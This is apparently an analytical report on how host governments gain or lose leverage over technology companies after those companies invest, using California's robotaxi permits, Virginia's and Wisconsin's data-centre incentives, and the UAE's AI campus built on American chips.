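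The new rules also require companies to report every crash under any permit. The state previously required crash reports only for test cars, although most companies sent them for commercial cars too and federal rules required them anyway. Companies must keep reporting to the state in the same format if the federal government drops its own requirement. Every quarter, they must also report the miles they have driven and each time a person had to move a driverless car that got stuck in a traffic lane. The DMV had previously learned of such stoppages from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

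Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine. If the officer leaves it in the car after a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward it. The notices are useful mainly as a record the DMV could cite when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

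The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit on 30 days' notice for reasons that include lapsed insurance, misleading information, unanswered questions and an unreasonable risk to the public. It can also act immediately if a company has misrepresented the safety of its system, if the system is under an open federal recall, or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the order stays in force until then. The department's director or a member of its staff presides. An Arizona company can avoid a suspension by certifying that it has fixed the fault, whereas in California the department must be satisfied first. A suspension also ends paid driverless rides, because the CPUC's permission depends on a valid DMV permit.

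### Cruise in 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options at the time were to suspend or revoke the permit. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

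Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. The department later said the footage had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise had told the officials that the car had dragged the woman.

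The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in every city, including Phoenix, Austin and Houston, where no order required it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

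Cruise never regained permission to drive in California without a person at the wheel. It returned to several cities in 2024 with human drivers, but that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on them. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension surely contributed, because Cruise lost a year in which Waymo grew quickly, but the crash and the company's handling of it contributed too. Officials in Arizona and Texas and General Motors' shareholders could read about both in the press. The fines were tiny by comparison. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500 to settle a case over the information it had withheld.

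Cruise's collapse shows that California could stop a company that had already invested heavily in the state, but not that it could make such a company behave better and stay, which is what a host government usually wants. Cruise's halving of its fleet in August 2023 comes closer to showing this, but it depended on the company's consent and the unspoken threat of a suspension.

The 2026 rules turned that improvised deal into a formal power. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, shrink its area, limit its hours, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car again, and it can impose any of these restrictions immediately in response to an imminent hazard. These milder penalties can give a host more leverage than the threat of suspension. Suspending a popular service would anger its riders and might drive the company away, so the company knows that officials will hesitate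 to do it. Officials can much more easily carry out a threat to bar its cars from one type of road.

### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix at the same time, in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. The company paused its freeway service nationwide, and in June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. It returned to freeways at the end of July with new software meant to handle construction and emergency road closures better, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

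The new software did not fix the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

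The DMV disagreed, and on 11 November it barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the driverless freeway service was an imminent hazard because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May.

Waymo could still test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so for those roads only, it was back to the first of California's four permits. Its service on ordinary streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week nationwide. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places where it had offered them.

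Before the department lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department had set no timetable by 18 November, and the restriction appears to have still been in force in early December.

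### Why Waymo complied

Waymo had little choice about obeying the order on California's freeways, but it went further than the order required and also stopped its freeway service in the three cities where it remained legal. It said it was working with the DMV to resume service, when it could have fought the finding in public or moved cars to friendlier states.

Fixed investment explains little of this leverage. Waymo has depots, chargers and trained staff in California, but its most valuable assets are its software and its cars, and it could truck the cars out of the state, as Uber did with its own in 2016.

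If Waymo moved its cars out of California, it would lose its customers there. It was already making more than a million trips a month in the state in September 2025, and has since expanded to more of the Los Angeles area. At an assumed $20 a trip, a million trips a month would bring in $240 million a year. Waymo could recover part of that by using the cars elsewhere, but leaving would still have cost it far more than the freeway ban, which loses it only the rides people give up because the journey is slower. Any state with as many potential riders would have this leverage, whether or not it hosted Waymo first.

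Waymo also needs more permits to expand. In August the CPUC cleared it to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties (Electrek, 2026), and the company was aiming for a million rides a week nationwide by the end of the year. The DMV, which had just called Waymo's freeway driving a hazard, must approve each new area or car model in California and can refuse if it thinks the cars pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo therefore had more reason to avoid a dispute with the DMV than a company with no plans to expand.

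Waymo's concern for its reputation best explains the pause in the other three markets. If one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix that week, the company would have had to explain why it was still using software there that California had just judged unsafe. Stopping everywhere may also have helped convince the DMV that Waymo took the problem seriously. The company had paused nationally in May, so it might have done so again without an order. But the wider pause in November came after the DMV's finding, not straight after the incidents, which suggests that the finding influenced the decision.

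The order may therefore change how Waymo builds its system as well as where it drives. Software that satisfies California will presumably go to the whole fleet, as the July update did. This gives California influence beyond its borders, but Waymo already had every reason to stop its cars driving into construction zones. Neither episode shows whether California could make a developer accept a costly change that the developer thought unnecessary.

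Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, had much less to lose, since it had no paying riders in California and a very large market at home. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permission to test without a driver. Pony.ai corrected the faulty code, and the federal regulator accepted the repair. The company later got a permit back for testing with a safety driver, but it has since moved its operations out of the state and now works in China. Commercial reasons may have mattered more than the DMV's treatment of it, but the permits were clearly not enough to keep it in California.

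### Launching elsewhere first

California has missed some early launches because of its caution. Waymo had been running public driverless rides near Phoenix for almost three years before it could charge for such rides in San Francisco, and both Aurora and Tesla launched in Texas. A state that mainly wants early launches, or the jobs that come with them, has good reason to prefer Arizona's approach.

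But the companies still came to California once the state allowed them to. Waymo built one of its largest businesses there under stricter rules, and in April 2026 Aurora welcomed the state's decision to allow autonomous truck testing, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026).

Tesla sells rides in the Bay Area without entering California's self-driving permit system. Its cars have a person in the driver's seat and operate under the kind of charter permit that a limousine company holds. A CPUC official said in March 2026 that this was not an autonomous vehicle service, so Tesla does not file the safety reports that Waymo does. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that need constant human supervision, an exemption that Uber tried to claim in 2016. The state will have significant leverage over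 Tesla only when the company wants to operate without a person in the driver's seat.

### Industry influence on the rules

Companies had many chances to shape the 2026 rules, which went through a workshop, a public hearing and two rounds of revision. The most visible concession was to drop the figures California had published for years on *disengagements*, the moments when a test car's software gives up control or a person takes over. Companies now report only failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that stakeholders had pushed for the new measure because the old one could be burdensome and included routine events unrelated to safety. Their argument is reasonable, since a cautious company whose drivers took over often would have looked worse than a reckless one. But the change also leaves the public with less information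 about test cars.

The industry also won permission for self-driving trucks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict them, and the DMV then wrote rules that allow them. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported that the developers' trade association praised the result as a "clear, workable path". Waymo has built support outside the industry too. When it asked the CPUC to approve its latest expansion, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in favour and two wrote against. The supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving, groups for blind people and several chambers of commerce.

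The same package of rules gave the DMV the power to restrict permits in part, and the DMV used it against the largest company in the business less than seven months later, although nobody had been hurt. An agency under the industry's control would hardly have done so, even if the developments above might look like the beginning of regulatory capture. Developers seem to have won rules they can accept, but the department kept the final decision on whether they may drive.

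### Cities without a veto

Cities have far less power than the state, although robotaxis mostly disrupt city streets and emergency services. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transport authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for a commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about self-driving cars that had blocked traffic for minutes or hours. The CPUC approved the service that August. In 2024 a bill that would have let local governments regulate robotaxis died in the legislature. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the bill could have seriously hampered the industry, because a single metropolitan area can contain dozens of cities with different rules.

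San Diego's public transport agency tried again in 2026, warning that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys and that the service would hurt taxi drivers. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the protest aside without deciding whether the agency was right. Staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They referred questions about driving safety to the DMV and those about local control to a separate proceeding on general policy. When it created the permit, the commission had already declined to give cities a veto.

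San Francisco had more success when it asked the legislature for something narrower. After its public safety officials complained about robotaxis, a 2024 law required companies to run a staffed emergency telephone line and to let officials move a stranded car. A power cut on 20 December 2025, before those requirements took effect, showed why the city wanted them. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, and dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, once waiting on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

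Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary exclusion zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. If the cars stay, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit, so local officials depend on the state to enforce the zone. The cars can return once the emergency is over, and the city still has no say in how many there are.

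## Virginia and Wisconsin: what data-centre hosts can change after construction

A company cannot move a data centre elsewhere, as Uber did with its test cars. The walls, substations and cooling plant are worth little anywhere else, so a finished data centre is the closest thing in the technology industry to the mines in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else, and in 2026 its Senate tried to take back the tax break that had helped to attract them. In the Wisconsin village of Mount Pleasant, by contrast, local governments spent heavily on a site before the company had built much.

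### How Northern Virginia became the largest market

Northern Virginia has about 13 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, more than twice as much as Beijing, the next largest market. These figures come from *Data Centers in Virginia*, published in December 2024 by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programmes for Virginia's legislature.

Northern Virginia's data-centre industry began in the mid-twentieth century, when data-processing companies settled near Washington to be close to the federal agencies they worked for. In the 1990s an internet exchange point, where separate networks exchange traffic, attracted telecommunications and early internet companies. The region also had a strong fibre network, cheap and reliable power, and land to build on. As the internet grew, companies put new data centres near existing ones to share information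 more quickly, and specialised builders and technicians followed. Loudoun County, beside Dulles airport, now has about half of the state's industry.

In 2010 Virginia exempted large data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, generators and similar purchases. The tax is at least 5.3 per cent. To qualify, a company must generally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In economically distressed areas, $75 million and ten jobs are enough. About 90 per cent of the industry, measured by power use, claims the exemption, which expires in 2035.

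It is hard to say how much of the industry came because of the tax break, since the region was already a hub before 2010. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) still uses that figure. JLARC was more cautious in 2024, writing that nobody can determine the exemption's importance precisely. Companies rank it among their main considerations, along with power, land and customers' needs. The locations of American data centres provide some evidence that exemptions matter. Of the country's main markets, only those in California and northern New Jersey lacked one, and both were small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

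The 90 per cent estimate also depends on what other states offer. JLARC attributed the exemption's influence to growing competition between states, so the figure should fall if Virginia's competitors withdraw their tax breaks.

### Who gains from the tax break

About 1,500 workers are on site at the height of a data centre's construction, but a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs only about 50 once it is running. JLARC credits the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, including those at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. Construction accounts for 59,000 of them. Virginia will therefore keep most of these jobs only while companies keep building there, which strengthens the companies' threat to put the next project elsewhere.

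The exemption has become much more expensive as the industry has grown. Companies reported to the state that they saved $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $1.94 billion in 2025. The 2025 savings come to more than $200,000 for each of the 9,395 people who worked at the participating data centres that year. JLARC staff presented its latest estimate in November 2026, which is that the exemption brought the state 22 cents in tax for every dollar companies saved between 2021 and 2025 (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). Two years earlier, JLARC had estimated 48 cents.

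Those estimates leave out local taxes, which bring in most of the revenue. The Virginia Department of Taxation counts both state and local taxes, and expects activity in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years to yield $5.3 billion in revenue, against $3.2 billion in tax savings. It follows each year's investments for five years. The method favours the exemption because it also counts existing jobs as a benefit, assuming that data centres might become obsolete and close if companies had to pay tax on new equipment. Even on this estimate, about two-thirds of the revenue goes to cities and counties, and the state gets back little more than half of what companies save.

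Loudoun County gains the most from data centres, which supplied 31 per cent of its tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, put the expected amount for this year at $1.3 billion. The county has used the money to lower its property tax rate for everyone else. Much of this revenue comes from an annual tax on the value of computer equipment, which depreciates fast and which companies replace about every five years. If companies kept their Loudoun buildings but put their next servers in Ohio, the county would lose a large part of its revenue within a few years.

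A county in this position has good reason to side with the industry. SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reports that Buddy Rizer, who has led Loudoun's economic development for almost twenty years, urged the legislature to honour the state's commitment to the industry. He said data-centre companies had invested more than $200 billion in Virginia, largely because of the tax break.

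Other electricity customers also depend on the industry. Utilities are building power plants and transmission lines to serve data centres, and all customers share the cost of the system. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, warned that if the industry shrank, the other customers would have to pay a larger share.

### What Virginia promised, and for how long

A company obtains the exemption by signing a memorandum of understanding with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), a state body. The memorandum sets its targets for investment and jobs. According to VEDP guidance, the company can start buying equipment tax-free before it has met the targets, but must repay the tax if it misses them by the agreed date.

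Virginia's tax exemption for data centres runs until 30 June 2035. Companies can keep it until 2040 if they commit to investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 if they commit to $100 billion and 2,500 jobs. By the end of 2024, only Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had such an agreement. For a company that built in 2020, the ordinary exemption amounts to a fifteen-year stabilisation promise, which is shorter than is typical in mining.

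Politicians disagree about how firmly the 2035 date binds the state. Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democrats in the House of Delegates argued that ending the exemption early would amount to breaking a contract. However, JLARC's 2024 report listed an earlier end among the legislature's options. It raised the possibility of legal challenges only over Amazon's extension, because Amazon had negotiated a separate agreement to build across the state on the understanding that it would receive the extension.

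The promise covers only sales tax on equipment and certain software, and it does not stop the legislature from taxing something else.

Local promises can be even weaker. In January 2024, a new majority on the board of King George County, south of Washington, used its first meeting to rescind a performance agreement that the previous board had approved for a data-centre project. Government Technology reported that the decision led to a lawsuit.

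### The 2026 budget fight

Early in 2026 the state Senate voted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years ahead of schedule. According to *Virginia has a data center boon* (Diaz and Levy, 2026), 21 Democrats and seven Republicans supported the move, which they expected to raise $1.6 billion a year. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted the money for teachers' pay, child care and other programmes. Lucas represents Portsmouth, on the coast far from Loudoun, while Luke Torian, Lucas's counterpart in the House, represents Prince William County, which has the state's second-largest cluster of data centres.

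The industry threatened to leave. The Data Center Coalition, its trade group, said the tax would "effectively halt investment". A letter described in Bisnow's *Tax Break Fight May Reshape The Most Important Data Center Market* cited the 90 per cent estimate as evidence that companies would build elsewhere. Lucas dismissed the threat, as did Richard Stuart, a Republican senator from King George County, who predicted, "This ain't going to slow this train down one iota." That March, with the exemption's future in doubt, Amazon bought more land in Northern Virginia for a data centre. The purchase suggests that Amazon wasn't about to leave, but it is weak evidence, since the company may have expected to win the argument or to keep its own extension.

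Some supporters of repeal hoped the companies would build elsewhere, because their constituents were tired of noise and new power lines. A company can't pressure a host by threatening to take its next project to another state if the host would be glad to see it go.

The House preferred to keep the exemption and attach environmental conditions. As DLA Piper (2026) summarised them, companies would have had to:

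- remove on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide, except backup generators, by July 2027;
- meet clean-energy targets ten years earlier than Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility;
- install cleaner backup generators by July 2031.

The two chambers could not agree, and the legislature adjourned in March without a budget. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) describes how the dispute ended. In June, with the state's first government shutdown approaching, the House dropped its environmental conditions and proposed leaving the question to a commission. Spanberger agreed. The Senate instead proposed a fee tied to data centres' emissions, which would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years. On 19 June negotiators settled on a tax on electricity use that would raise at most $1.2 billion over the same period, and they left the exemption unchanged. Both chambers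 passed the budget three days later, and Spanberger signed it on 30 June.

Cline, Heckt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Virginia legislators advance $205 billion budget including new tax on data centers* that the budget also tightened the rules on noise and water. State regulators will set a noise limit for data centres, and from 2030 a facility that exceeds it will face a fine of $32,500 a day. Local noise ordinances had capped civil penalties at $500. The new restrictions on cooling water apply mainly to future data centres in areas where water is scarce, but the legislature also asked for a study of how to retrofit existing ones.

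The Virginia Senate's demand for better terms after companies had built fits the pattern Vernon described. Aton notes that the industry had until then protected its tax breaks by threatening to move. The main obstacle in 2026 was opposition from the House and governor, who worried about the state's reputation.

Their worry was reasonable, since Virginia wants investment from many industries, and any of them might notice a broken promise. But the promise had become far more expensive than anyone expected in 2010, and a state that can never revise such a promise has to keep paying for its early mistakes.

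### What the electricity tax takes

From July 2026 to June 2028, data-centre operators pay $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour they use. If the tax raises more than $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess in proportion to each operator's use. The cap therefore takes effect at:

**$600 million ÷ $0.011 per kilowatt-hour ≈ 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or 54.5 terawatt-hours, a year**

The cap corresponds to a constant load of about 6,200 megawatts. JLARC put the demand from Virginia's data centres at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024. At that level around the clock, they would owe about $490 million a year. Another 1,500 megawatts were under construction at the time, enough to take the total past the cap.

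Once revenue from this tax reaches the cap, further growth brings the state no more money from it. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* gives an example in which the state collects $650 million in a year and returns $50 million. An operator with 1 per cent of the total use receives $500,000 of that refund.

The tax can raise at most 31 per cent of the $1.94 billion that companies saved through the exemption in the 2025 fiscal year. That saving doubled in two years and may well keep rising, while the cap on the tax is fixed. Together, the two measures still leave the industry with a large net tax break.

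For an individual operator, the tax is much too small to justify leaving. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full load all year would pay about $9.6 million, or $19 million over the two years. In the first section's invented example, moving a finished data centre cost $1 billion. Even a tenth of that would be about five times the two-year tax.

The tax also falls on the part of the business that is hardest to move. Ending the exemption would have raised the price of new servers, which a company can install in another state. The electricity tax applies to every operating data centre, even if its owner plans no further purchases. A company can reduce its bill by moving computing work elsewhere, but that leaves an expensive building partly idle. The legislature got around a promise about equipment purchases by raising money from investments that companies had already made.

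Both sides will soon be bargaining again. The budget requires a joint legislative subcommittee to review the exemption and recommend, by 15 December 2026, ways for the state to raise revenue directly from data centres. The electricity tax lapses in 2028 unless the legislature renews it. In Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, a Holland & Knight lawyer advises companies planning long-term investments to consider that the terms may change again. The Data Center Coalition responded to the deal by saying Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". The tax is only five months old as of early December, so it is too soon to tell whether companies will act on that judgement.

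### Where else the companies could build

The threat to leave Virginia depends on the terms other states offer, and those are getting worse. *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026) reports that 38 states offered data centres incentives in April 2026, and that legislators in at least 28 of them had proposed ending or shrinking those incentives that year. By September, more than ten states had paused or cancelled tax exemptions, according to Wall Street Journal findings cited in *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* (McGeever, 2026).

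| State | Change | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | New tax on electricity; equipment exemption kept | Existing and new data centres |
| Washington | End of the exemption for replacement equipment | Existing data centres |
| Ohio | Pause on new applications for the exemption | New applicants |
| New Jersey | Move to cancel the unspent half of a $500 million tax credit programme | New applicants |

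Washington's change is the clearest case of the obsolescing bargain. The state kept its tax break for companies that had yet to build and removed it for those replacing equipment in existing data centres. The industry objected that this would make it more expensive to install efficient new machines. Ohio and New Jersey did the reverse, mostly cutting off newcomers, which saves money without breaking promises to companies already receiving incentives. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the state's original estimate, but Governor Mike DeWine stopped only new applications. New Jersey had already awarded half of its credits to a single project when legislators moved to eliminate the rest.

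Either kind of retreat strengthens Virginia's position by making the alternatives less attractive. States that cut their incentives in the same year therefore gain some of a cartel's bargaining power, even without coordinating.

But the retreat from tax breaks is far from complete. A bill to repeal Arizona's failed in the spring. Indiana's Senate voted to make data centres give local governments 1 per cent of what they saved through sales tax exemptions, but after the industry lobbied, the final law counted only savings on electricity. New Hampshire, Oregon and Colorado all considered new incentives. Texas, one of the fastest-growing markets, still has its exemption, although its lieutenant governor has asked the state Senate to study the cost, which could reach $3.3 billion in 2028–29. As long as a few large states with enough land and power keep offering incentives, a company can credibly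 threaten to build its next project there.

Local voters have been narrowing the choice further. In November 2026 they decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) identified one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opposition was probably already strong in the places that held votes. In a national poll that January, 37 per cent of adults said they would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it.

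These measures mostly restrict construction, so a town that passes one avoids the disruption of a new data centre but gains no influence over a company. They may still help hosts elsewhere, because an existing data centre with a power connection becomes harder to replace when communities refuse new sites. Its host can then ask for more before the owner considers leaving.

### Mount Pleasant's sunk costs

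In 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, agreed to invest $10 billion in a display factory in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, and create as many as 13,000 jobs. Wisconsin offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. The village and the surrounding county borrowed heavily to buy land and homes and extend roads and water pipes to the site. Foxconn put up several buildings but never built the huge factory it had described.

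Here the host had the sunk costs. If Foxconn had left, the local governments would have kept their debts and a large, mostly empty site, with none of the leverage that Vernon's theory describes. They had to rely on the terms already in their contracts.

The state's contract protected it well, because Foxconn could claim credits only for people it had hired and money it had invested. In 2020 Wisconsin refused to pay credits for 2019, after finding that Foxconn had only 281 eligible employees instead of the required minimum of 520. In April 2021 the two sides agreed on a much smaller deal, with up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. Wisconsin had not paid Foxconn any credits, so it had none to claw back. As a further safeguard, the local contract required Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion.

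Microsoft began buying land at the site in 2023 and has since announced investments of more than $7 billion there, including a data centre designed to train AI models. It could use the land, roads and water supply that local governments had prepared for Foxconn, so the village's spending was less of a loss than it had seemed in 2021. Much of this was luck, since nobody in 2017 could have counted on an AI boom.

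For data centres, Wisconsin has moved closer to Virginia's approach. In 2023 it created its own sales tax exemption. Plautz and Tomich report that this will cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and $369 million a year afterwards. With Foxconn, the state paid only after it saw results, whereas an exemption lets a company keep the money starting with its first purchase. A legislature that later wants some of that money back has to fight for it, as Virginia's did.

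Wisconsin communities have had the most influence over Microsoft where it has not yet built. In October 2025 the company dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, the village next to Mount Pleasant, after residents objected. It presumably gave way easily because it had invested little there and could look for another site nearby.

### No terms on AI

Officials in Virginia and Wisconsin bargained over jobs, taxes, electricity, water and noise. None of their conditions concerned how companies train, test or release AI systems. Virginia came closest when it asked the subcommittee on tax policy to evaluate the effect of AI on employment, one of ten items in the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*.

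In 2025 Virginia's legislature tried to regulate AI developers by passing a bill to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The bill was ordinary legislation that would have applied to companies doing business in the state whether or not they had a data centre there. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, partly on the grounds that it would discourage investment. In this case the wish to attract technology companies weakened the state's influence over AI.

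Virginia could have attached more conditions to its tax break. JLARC suggested requiring companies to adopt certified energy-management systems in return, and several other states attach conditions on clean energy. West Virginia's legislators considered reserving their incentives for coal-powered data centres. A state could similarly require independent safety tests of any AI model trained in a subsidised building. A company could refuse and pay the sales tax, so the condition could cost it no more than the exemption was worth. For the largest companies in Virginia, that would be a great deal of money, enough to pay for some testing.

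However, such a condition would often bind a landlord rather than an AI developer. Many operators lease space to other businesses, often twenty or more in one building, and do not control the software their tenants run. The state would have to make the operator responsible for its tenants' conduct, and some tenants would move their work to a building without the condition.

Training is also the easiest work to move. Cloud services need to be near their users to avoid delay, which helps tie them to Northern Virginia. JLARC points out that training a large language model doesn't require being near users, so companies can do it far from the established markets. Virginia therefore has the least leverage over training, which is the work a government worried about AI would most want to influence.

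## The United Arab Emirates: hosting AI data centres on American chips

Companies can train AI models far from their customers if they have chips, power and money. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has power and money. In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, it announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about as much power as all of Virginia's data centres used in 2024. But the best chips come from American companies, and the American government decides whether they can be exported. The UAE therefore has to bargain with the American government as well as the companies, while Virginia had to bargain only with companies.

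### The campus and its first tenant

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so G42 and the host government are hard to tell apart.

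The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and the software company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. In its directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judges that G42 probably owns the chips as well and expects the full gigawatt to cost $37.9 billion.

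OpenAI is therefore closer to a tenant than to one of Vernon's mining companies. G42 bears most of the sunk cost, much as local governments in Mount Pleasant did when they prepared a site for Foxconn. If OpenAI left, G42 would have to find another user for the expensive buildings.

The two governments also reached a preliminary agreement on chips. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. In October 2025, G42 was still discussing the other 4 gigawatts of the campus with large American cloud companies, according to Maccioni (2025).

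Little of this was in operation by the end of 2026. On 18 November Epoch AI still listed the site's working capacity as zero. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, some months after the third-quarter target given in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). It is not clear whether any chips are running in them yet. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, based partly on satellite images from November 2025.

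### What each side can withhold

| Party | What it controls | What it could withhold before construction | What it could withhold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and G42 | Land, power and capital | The site and the money | Electricity, further investment and, in the extreme case, the buildings and chips |
| OpenAI and other American companies | Models, software and skilled staff | Their commitment to use the site | New models, updates and expansion |
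| US government | Chip exports, and the law that binds American companies | Export licences | Replacement chips, and American companies' freedom to keep operating there |

Before construction, the American government had the strongest position, because a data centre without advanced chips is of little use for AI. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei around the time of an earlier deal with Microsoft. However, its compliance was limited, because its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went to another investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoun controls.

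Vernon's theory suggests the UAE should gain power once the data centres are running. It could charge more for electricity, for instance. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the 2025 announcement, adds that Gulf governments could freeze their payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

The UAE would gain less from seizing the data centres than from taking over a copper mine. The chips would still work, but OpenAI would stop sending new models and Nvidia could no longer legally sell G42 replacements. China could not easily fill the gap. In 2025, public estimates put Huawei's AI chip production for the year at about 400,000, fewer than China itself wanted, and a planned deployment in Malaysia involved just 3,000.

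The less drastic options are more believable. For example, the UAE could make the remaining 4 gigawatts conditional on better terms, as California requires a new approval for each new robotaxi area. The UAE has a lot of electricity to offer or refuse. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

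### A permission that expires with the chips

G42 began spending before it had permission to import the chips. Work on the site started in June 2025, and by December contractors had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. The US Commerce Department did not approve G42's first large purchase until November. The approval covered up to 35,000 chips, enough for about 100 megawatts, while G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year.

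Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that the department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before approving the sale, and attached security and reporting conditions. By July 2026 only a first batch of chips had arrived. During this period the UAE had already incurred costs it could not recover, and the United States could withhold chips to extract concessions.

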